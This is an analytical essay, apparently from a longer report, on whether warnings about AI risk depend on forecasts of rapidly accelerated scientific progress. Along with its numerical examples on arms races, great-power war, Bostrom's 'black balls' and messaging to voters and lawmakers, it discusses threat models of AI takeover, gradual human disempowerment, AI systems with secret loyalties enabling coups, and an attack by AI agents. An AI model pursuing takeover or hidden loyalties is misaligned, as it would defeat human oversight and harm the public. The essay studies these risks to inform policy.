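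They do think a sudden change is likely, because gradual improvement can have abrupt effects. In a nuclear chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If every 100 neutrons lead to 99 in the next round, the reaction has practically died out after 1,000 rounds. If they lead to 101, there are about 21,000 times as many neutrons as at the start. Similarly, human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains and are just three or four times as large, but only humans have travelled to the moon.

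AI might cross a capability threshold when it becomes able to build better AI. Nobody knows where such thresholds are, so steady gains on test scores offer little reassurance, and Yudkowsky and Soares want people to act before AI looks dangerous.

Their claim that speed does not affect the outcome also assumes that people could not use extra time to make AI safe. If researchers had a 5% chance each year of solving the problem, they would have a 23% chance of solving it within five years and a 79% chance within thirty. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, they would have only a 3% chance within thirty years. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can reasonably say that slow progress leads to the same outcome, but someone who thinks the problem is difficult though not hopeless should care a great deal about speed.

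Speed also matters for their remedy, because they want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and an international ban takes years to negotiate. In both cases, only the speed of AI progress matters. If AI became superintelligent next year, slow progress in other fields, such as drug trials that still took a decade, would not help.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Humanity could also lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP, and consumers, who mostly live on their wages, account for about 70% of spending. Governments depend on workers' taxes, which gives them a reason to listen to voters.

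If AI did most work better and more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose business to those that didn't. Wages would disappear, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Citizens might try to use the law to protect their position, but AI-based companies would have more and more money to spend on changing the law and public opinion.

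People might not notice for a long time that they were losing their say in what the economy produced, because the economy could be growing quickly and investments or government payments could keep them rich by today's standards. In the worst case, AI systems would eventually outbid people for land and energy, and people could no longer afford necessities.

None of this requires faster science. If labour's share of income started at 60% and shrank by a twentieth each year, it would fall to about 36% in ten years and 13% in thirty, though no single year would look like a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues think speed could still make things worse. If AI develops faster than governments can regulate it, companies will have to pay taxes and follow safety rules when they employ people but not when they use AI, which gives them another reason to replace their staff.

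Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out people who fight back and includes only feedback loops that make the danger worse. He expects people to argue about what AI is doing to them, form movements for and against it, and perhaps come into serious conflict. A process that takes decades gives them plenty of time to change its course.

This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people lose power without resisting. But strikes work because employers need workers, so resistance is most likely to succeed while people still do much of the work. If labour's share shrank by 5% each year, workers would keep at least half of their present share for more than 13 years, compared with less than two and a half years if it shrank by 25% each year. The argument holds at either speed, but fast adoption would leave people much less time to use the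 power they have.

### Attacks and coups

A terrorist with a capable AI adviser would not need new science either. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a biological weapon that could kill billions and would take five people with moderate skills a year to make. He thinks some group would probably use it within a few years, since both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get biological and nuclear weapons.

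AI could increase this danger just by spreading skills that experts already have, which is what Amodei fears. Suppose that one person in a million would cause mass death if they could. If 10,000 people have the necessary skill, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them would want to use it this way. If AI gives the skill to ten million people, about ten of them would want to. Bostrom finds it plausible that the real share is higher than one in a million.

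An attacker would also need equipment and materials. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, rather than letting anyone buy a machine to make it. Faster science might even reduce this danger by bringing better vaccines and earlier detection, as long as it did not also make new weapons easier to design.

The AI-enabled coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe mostly depend on capable AI too. A secret loyalty in an AI system becomes dangerous once a government trusts that system with something important, such as an army. That could happen after decades of slow progress, although inspectors would have had longer to learn to find such loyalties.

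The faster AI improves, the more a small group gains by keeping the best AI for itself. If everyone else is six months behind, doubling the pace of improvement roughly doubles the group's advantage, even if no other technology changes. Openly replacing soldiers with robots takes many good robots, so faster science and industry would bring that danger closer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the more extreme possibility that a company could build a robot army from scratch, which would require very rapid industrial growth.

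### War between great powers

Rapid growth could cause a war by changing which country is strongest. Some political scientists use the term "Thucydides' Trap" for cases where the leading power uses its remaining advantage to attack a rising rival. Suppose a rival has 70% of the leader's military strength. It catches up in 18 years if it gains 2% on the leader each year, in about six years at 6%, and in two years at 20%.

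It is not obvious which of these is more dangerous. Over eighteen years, diplomats would have time to find a settlement, but the leader would also have many occasions to consider attacking. Two years might be too short to prepare a major war, but leaders would have to decide quickly and with poor information about how strong the other side had become.

A single invention could also matter more than the general pace of progress. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough well-protected nuclear weapons to strike back after a surprise attack, partly because neither could find all of the other's submarines. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track. Whichever country attacked first might then have escaped serious damage, so each would have been afraid to wait. An effective missile defence could create the same fear. Ordinary military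 research might produce either invention without a technology explosion.

War could break out over an expected technology explosion even if the explosion never comes. Jedlička thinks some of the worst disruption may come from people's expectations about advanced AI, before the AI arrives. He gives the example of a solvent bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, a government that expects its rival to gain a permanent lead has a motive to attack now, even if that expectation is wrong.

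### Black balls in the urn

Arguments about new weapons seem to need the acceleration premise more than any others discussed so far, because the weapons have to be invented first. But scientists would presumably invent most of them at the ordinary pace of progress too, only later.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided one so far through luck. Nuclear bombs, for example, require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If physicists had discovered in the 1930s that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough to make one, a single person could have destroyed a city.

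Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at stopping dangerous individuals and at cooperating. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

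If he is right, the danger depends on which technologies people reach, and speed mainly determines when they reach them. Suppose each year's worth of progress at today's pace has a 0.2% chance of producing a black ball. A century's worth then has an 18% chance, whether it takes a hundred years or ten. The chance of a black ball within the next ten years is 2% at today's pace, 6% at three times that pace and 18% at ten times.

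A delay would still be valuable if people used it to prepare. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the defence arrives before the weapon. Whether a general speed-up helps or hurts depends on which would normally come first. Suppose governments need five years to install a defence, however fast science moves. If scientists would normally invent the defence ten years before the weapon, faster science could leave too little time to install it, but if they would invent it ten years after, faster science would shorten the period without protection.

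| When scientists normally invent the defence | Years without protection at today's pace | Three times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years before the weapon | 0 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 10 years after the weapon | 15 | 8.3 | 6 |

Faster science shortens the dangerous period if a weapon is invented before the defence against it, but if the defence is invented first, governments have less time to install it before the weapon arrives. A writer who warns that acceleration will make new weapons more dangerous is therefore making an assumption about the order of inventions, or about how long defences take to install, and should state it.

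Stopping all technological progress would remove the danger of new weapons, but Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe too. He is more hopeful about restraint in particular fields, such as research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium. For the worst "black balls", his term for technologies that would by default destroy civilization, he sees no general solution without extreme surveillance. In his example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for signs that someone is starting to build a weapon. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. The same system would be very useful to anyone planning the kind of coup that Davidson and his colleagues describe, so it could make that danger much worse.

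### Factories and overlapping crises

Much larger nuclear arsenals would depend more on manufacturing than on research, because several countries already know how to build warheads. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. Physicists made that rise possible by inventing nuclear weapons, but another tenfold rise would only require building more of them.

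If industry grows 3% a year, it becomes ten times as large in 78 years. At 9% a year that takes 27 years, and at 30% nine. If a robot economy doubled its output every year, as Binder calculates it could, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years, even without faster science.

Governments would also have to want the extra warheads. The world had about 70,000 in 1986 and has far fewer now, although its economy has grown a great deal. So far, politics has limited arsenals more than industrial capacity has, and more capacity would not necessarily change that.

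A rush to claim resources in space would likewise need an industrial boom, cheaper launches, and machines that can work there with little help. At the ordinary pace of progress, governments would probably have decades to agree on who may take what. This warning is therefore much less urgent without rapid growth, though the early rules might still last a long time.

The warning about overlapping crises depends more directly on speed, because the same problems would be easier to handle one at a time. In the example of twenty crises a century, a tenfold speed-up raises the share of time with two or more under way from 6% to 91%. A threefold speed-up still raises it to 34%, so showing that "a century in a decade" is an exaggeration would weaken the case for preparing but not remove it.

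### Whether slow progress could be worse

People may be more careful about a sudden danger than a gradual one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares very fast AI progress to the first atomic bomb test and to the particle collider at CERN. Both had a definite moment when something terrible might have happened, so people could ask whether to go ahead. When AI abilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without checking whether it is safe.

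The post describes this as a guess based on very few examples, and the history of nuclear tests only partly supports it. A clear moment of decision makes people do the calculations, but they can still get them wrong. Before the first test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and correctly concluded that it could not. But they predicted that the Castle Bravo test in 1954 would yield about six megatons, and it yielded fifteen because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

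Slow progress also gives more developers time to catch up. Carlsmith points out that as more groups become able to build dangerous AI, at least one is more likely to be careless. If each has an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* uses a similar point to argue for reaching AGI soon, while only a handful of companies would have to agree to go slowly afterwards. It concedes that reaching AGI later and then progressing slowly would be even better if it were achievable. The plan has the same weakness as Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then pause, because companies might hurry and then not slow down.

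According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Narayanan argued in a debate with Cotra that if weak models spread first, people can build up defences as the models get stronger. If the first model to spread widely is already very powerful, they face the whole problem at once. This is a reason to prefer steady progress to a long halt followed by a jump.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote *AI 2027*, now proposes deliberately slowing AI down. His "Plan A", as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it from an interview, would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower, more open development. The extra time is meant to be used for making AI safe, spreading its benefits and preventing a few people from gaining enormous power. The plan would slow AI's own improvement, whose speed matters most for takeovers and coups. Other sciences could continue at their present pace but would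 wait longer for help from more capable AI.

Slower AI progress would also expose the world to its existing dangers for another decade. If nuclear war and similar threats carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, ten more years add about one percentage point. In the example based on Carlsmith's steps, slow progress reduced the risk of takeover by seven points compared with fast progress. With those numbers, the slower route would be safer overall unless the existing dangers were about seven times as great.

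## Whether sharing the premise helps or hurts the case for caution

Many warnings about AI would still apply if science kept its present pace, so writers who want caution don't have to mention a century of progress in a decade. If they do, they can hold AI companies to their own forecasts and explain why people should act soon. But they also give doubters a claim to reject and may encourage people who would rather race.

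### Asserting it, making it a condition, or leaving it out

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call a century of progress in under a decade "in fact likely", but one of their proposals uses this premise only as a condition. They suggest that countries agree now on limits to claiming resources in space, which would take effect only if an intelligence explosion has begun or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A government that expects neither can sign without giving up much.

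Leticia García Martínez argues for caution without the premise of rapidly accelerated progress. She briefs British lawmakers for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) compares AI with other risky industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can bear several times its maximum expected load, drug companies have to run trials, and aircraft makers need a certificate before a plane carries passengers. If AI is comparable, its developers should have to meet strict standards too. An opponent can dispute the comparison, but the argument doesn't depend on how fast science will advance.

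How much risk readers see in the argument depends partly on how likely they think acceleration is. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if science accelerates and 5% if it doesn't. A receptive reader gives acceleration a 30% chance, and a sceptic gives it 2%. The table shows the overall risk each would see if they accepted the rest of the argument.

| What the writer argues | Receptive reader | Sceptic |
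|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous if science accelerates | 6% | 0.4% |
| AI carries at least a 5% risk at any speed | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 9.5% | 5.3% |

For the receptive reader, 6 of the 9.5 points come from acceleration (30% of 20%) and the other 3.5 from the chance that it doesn't happen. A case that rests on acceleration alone keeps nearly two-thirds of its force with this reader and less than a tenth with the sceptic. It is stronger than the argument without the premise only for people who think the chance of acceleration is above 25%.

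Making both arguments gives the highest figure for either reader, but only if the sceptic keeps listening. Some sceptics may hear "a century in a decade" and dismiss everything else the writer says. If half the audience is receptive, adding the premise raises the average unless more than nine in ten sceptics stop listening. If only a tenth is receptive, adding it lowers the average once about 15% of sceptics stop listening. The premise is therefore much safer to use with people who already half believe it than with the general public.

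### Holding companies to their own forecasts

A critic can ask what precautions Altman would owe the public if his forecast of up to a thousand years of progress in one year were right, without believing the forecast. If AI companies believe their forecasts, they should prepare for what would follow, and if they don't, they should stop repeating them to investors. Listeners don't have to trust the companies either, because the critic treats the forecast as a commitment the companies have made, not as evidence of how fast progress will be.

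A company can accept the forecast and still refuse the precautions, on the grounds that delay would cause deaths or let a rival win. A critic who argues from the shared forecast therefore also needs the other side to admit that such rapid progress would be dangerous. Amodei and Altman have both admitted this, so the argument works against them, but not against Andreessen, who thinks slowing down is the danger.

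Anthropic has made the argument a rule for itself by including a threshold for AI-driven progress in its safety policy. But a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did in February. A promise that applies only if progress becomes very fast is easy to make while that seems remote, and it becomes harder to keep just when it starts to apply. A law with the same condition would be harder to drop.

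Campaigners also quote company leaders as witnesses. This is a different argument because it requires the audience to trust those leaders. García Martínez noticed that if she said AI could cause extinction, lawmakers were likely to ask how, and she then had to prove the claim herself. She prefers to show them the one-sentence 2023 statement and let them read the list of signatories, which includes Altman and Amodei. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had publicly backed the campaign.

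Some lawmakers answered that the chief executives were hyping AI to attract investment, a charge that critics of the industry also make. She replies that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton give the same warning, that Hinton left Google to do so, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This is a good reply, but it relies on people who have less to gain instead of on the chief executives.

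### Whether preparation is cheap if nobody needs it

MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to people who doubt the forecast by arguing that much of the preparation is "low-cost when it is not needed". They compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before they see signs of a fire.

One proposal is to let civil servants in sensitive posts use the best AI models. Governments would have to change some security rules, agree on confidentiality with the developers and train their staff. If no intelligence explosion came, they would still have officials who knew how to use ordinary AI. The main drawback might be that this takes attention, which is scarcer than it seems. The British MPs whom García Martínez briefs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mostly deal with constituents' problems.

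The comparison with insurance fits one of their proposals for slowing the explosion much less well. The proposal is for a leading power, such as the United States with its allies, to build a lead big enough that it could slow down when change was fastest. A lead is expensive whether or not the explosion comes, and trying to build one could provoke a rival to race, whereas buying insurance does not make a fire more likely.

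Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that either measure would prevent 100 units of harm if science accelerated and none if it didn't. If the drawbacks of giving officials access to AI equal one unit of harm, the measure is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the chance of acceleration is above 1%, including the sceptic. If the drawbacks of building a lead equal 20 units, the threshold is 20%. If the attempt also has a 30% chance of provoking a rival into doing 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to 35%, and even the receptive reader should reject it.

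MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that "much" of the preparation is cheap, so the example doesn't refute them. However, it does mean that the insurance analogy supports only their cheap proposals. They can recommend those to almost anybody, but to justify the expensive ones they have to show that the forecast is fairly likely to come true.

### Urgency and missed dates

The premise gives people a reason to act now, because a government that waits for proof may have only months left to respond. But it may also hurt the case for caution, because it sounds absurd to anyone who has seen only mediocre AI. A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Someone like that may decide that a person who expects a century of progress in a decade has poor judgement about everything else too.

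Writers can answer the objection by saying which of their warnings need the premise and which don't. This works logically, but a busy listener may stop listening before hearing the distinction. Experience may change such people's minds more than argument does. García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, writes that visible changes are making the issue feel immediate, and recalls her surprise at seeing a self-driving car on her street.

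A second objection is that urgent warnings tend to come with dates, and people remember the dates that turn out wrong. Narayanan still brings up the 2016 prediction by Hinton, one of the experts campaigners rely on most, that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Hinton said that people should therefore stop training radiologists. Forecasters can protect themselves by giving ranges and publishing their revisions, as the *AI 2027* team does. They can also leave the date open, as MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly do, but that may make their warnings less urgent.

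An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang suggests that the case for caution may lose little urgency if it leaves out the premise of rapid progress. They divided 2,440 American adults into four groups in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no date. The abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that nearer dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, or more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

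Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible. They may be right, but the result doesn't show that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 one, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the threshold for statistical significance. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation, so it is evidence against a large effect of nearer dates, but not against a small one. The experiment also varied the forecast date of AI's arrival, whereas the acceleration premise is about how fast science would move afterwards.

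### Racing

People who accept the premise may want to go faster, either to beat a rival country, as the proposed American Manhattan Project would try to do, or to get cures sooner. Writers arguing for caution who convince readers that progress will be rapid, but not that it is dangerous, have made things worse by their own standards.

Writers can reduce this risk by explaining the danger of losing control before they describe the potential gains. There is some evidence that rivalry with China does not automatically defeat the case for caution. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports on a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, where members took the possibility of AGI seriously. Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi said of AI, whether American or Chinese, that "it should not be released until we know it's safe". This is only one remark at one hearing, and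 the US government later adopted the language of a race.

Ordinary voters may respond similarly. In focus groups in the summer of 2026, some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of these men wanted a binding international agreement, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

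### Whether warnings recruit builders

Some people hear a warning about very powerful AI and decide to build it. In 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The same year, he co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others. In early 2023 Musk signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, and four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI.

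Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, a hostile account by the philosopher Émile Torres, traces the pattern further back. In 2006 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and dangers of AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. Afterwards Hassabis asked for money from the investor Peter Thiel, another founder of the conference, and Thiel provided $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind the next year, after Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded him of the danger. In 2021 Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic.

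Altman has confirmed part of this story. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. He said, in Salon's lightly edited quotation, that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but he was there when OpenAI began, so he is a strong source on that point. He has less direct knowledge of how DeepMind was funded.

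These cases do not show that the acceleration premise in particular recruits builders. The broader idea that AGI was possible and would matter enormously seems to have drawn these people in. Some of the material wasn't a warning. A mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001 included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity" among its topics, and Legg contributed to it years before DeepMind existed. Legg might well have gone on to build AI without hearing any warnings. Torres suggests that there might be no race to AGI if the people who warn about it had kept quiet, but this can't be tested.

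Defenders of the warnings could add that the warnings also drew people into safety work, and that the idea of AGI would have spread anyway as AI improved. Both points are plausible. The warnings are also probably less likely to draw new companies into building AGI now, since investors no longer need to hear from Yudkowsky that it might be valuable. But the United States has no public project to build AGI, so a vivid account of what the first country to get it could do might still persuade somebody important in government to start one.

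### What moves the public and officials

No published survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the same warning with and without the premise of faster science, though several studies test something close to this.

The research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the researchers replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, the attack by AI agents that also alarmed Amodei. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering.

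The researchers also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that the risks sounded like Hollywood, so the incident may not explain all of the change in participants' reactions. Focus groups are also too small to measure public opinion. Still, the size of the change in reactions suggests that a real event persuades people better than a forecast by someone who sells the technology.

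Engagious also tested a script from the opposite side, which promised exponential improvements in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these claims. This is the closest thing to a public test of the acceleration premise. People may also disbelieve a warning that begins with the same forecast, although they sometimes accept a frightening claim more readily than a pleasant one.

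Trippenbach and colleagues, who want more public pressure for AI regulation, think scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic because people have trouble with exponential growth. They did not test that explanation, but in October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. This method ranks messages against one another, so the low-ranked ones might still have persuaded people on their own.

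Support for regulation doesn't seem to depend on a forecast. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey that described federal oversight to 1,007 likely American voters in eight ways, none of which mentioned faster science. Between 59% and 78% were in favour. One description compared AI with new drugs, as García Martínez does, and 68% preferred that kind of formal review to light-touch regulation. The participants came from online panels that people choose to join, and the institute's polls are popular with campaigners, but the margins are too large for a small bias to explain. Engagious likewise found in July that people supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

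Getting people to care enough to act is harder. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did rank it that high. Allowing for rounding, about 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Persuading more people that AI could be catastrophic would evidently not be enough to make it an election issue, and persuading them that science will also speed up tenfold seems even less likely to do so.

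A more committed audience can react very differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose argument does not need rapid scientific progress. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70% after the talk. These people had chosen to attend, so they were hardly typical, and there was no comparison group.

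Officials seem to want to know what specific harm a law would address before they act. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, an older POLITICO report, quotes Congressman Ted Lieu, who had once said that advanced AI left him "freaked out". He now said that being scared was not enough, and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop before he could legislate. In September 2026 the Hugging Face incident provided an example of such a harm. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response.

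Yet British lawmakers have accepted a strong claim about the future. Staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians had done so by February 2026, after about 140 introductory briefings. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, so later signatures partly reflect trust in other lawmakers as well as the argument. Eleven MPs from three parties have since sponsored an amendment about catastrophic AI risk, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

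The lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement agreed that specialised AI for science and medicine boosts growth, and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The statement does not use accelerated progress as a reason for alarm, so a lawmaker who hopes for faster cures can sign it alongside one who thinks the whole forecast is hype. ControlAI's results show that a campaign can succeed without the premise, but not that including it would have lost any signatures.

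A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask people how likely they think "a century in a decade" of progress is, then show half of them a warning that includes the phrase and the other half the same warning without it. With about 1,300 people in each group, they could usually detect a five-point difference in support for regulation, if about 70% supported it to begin with. They would need more people to find out whether the premise raises support among receptive readers and lowers it among sceptics, as the worked example assumes.
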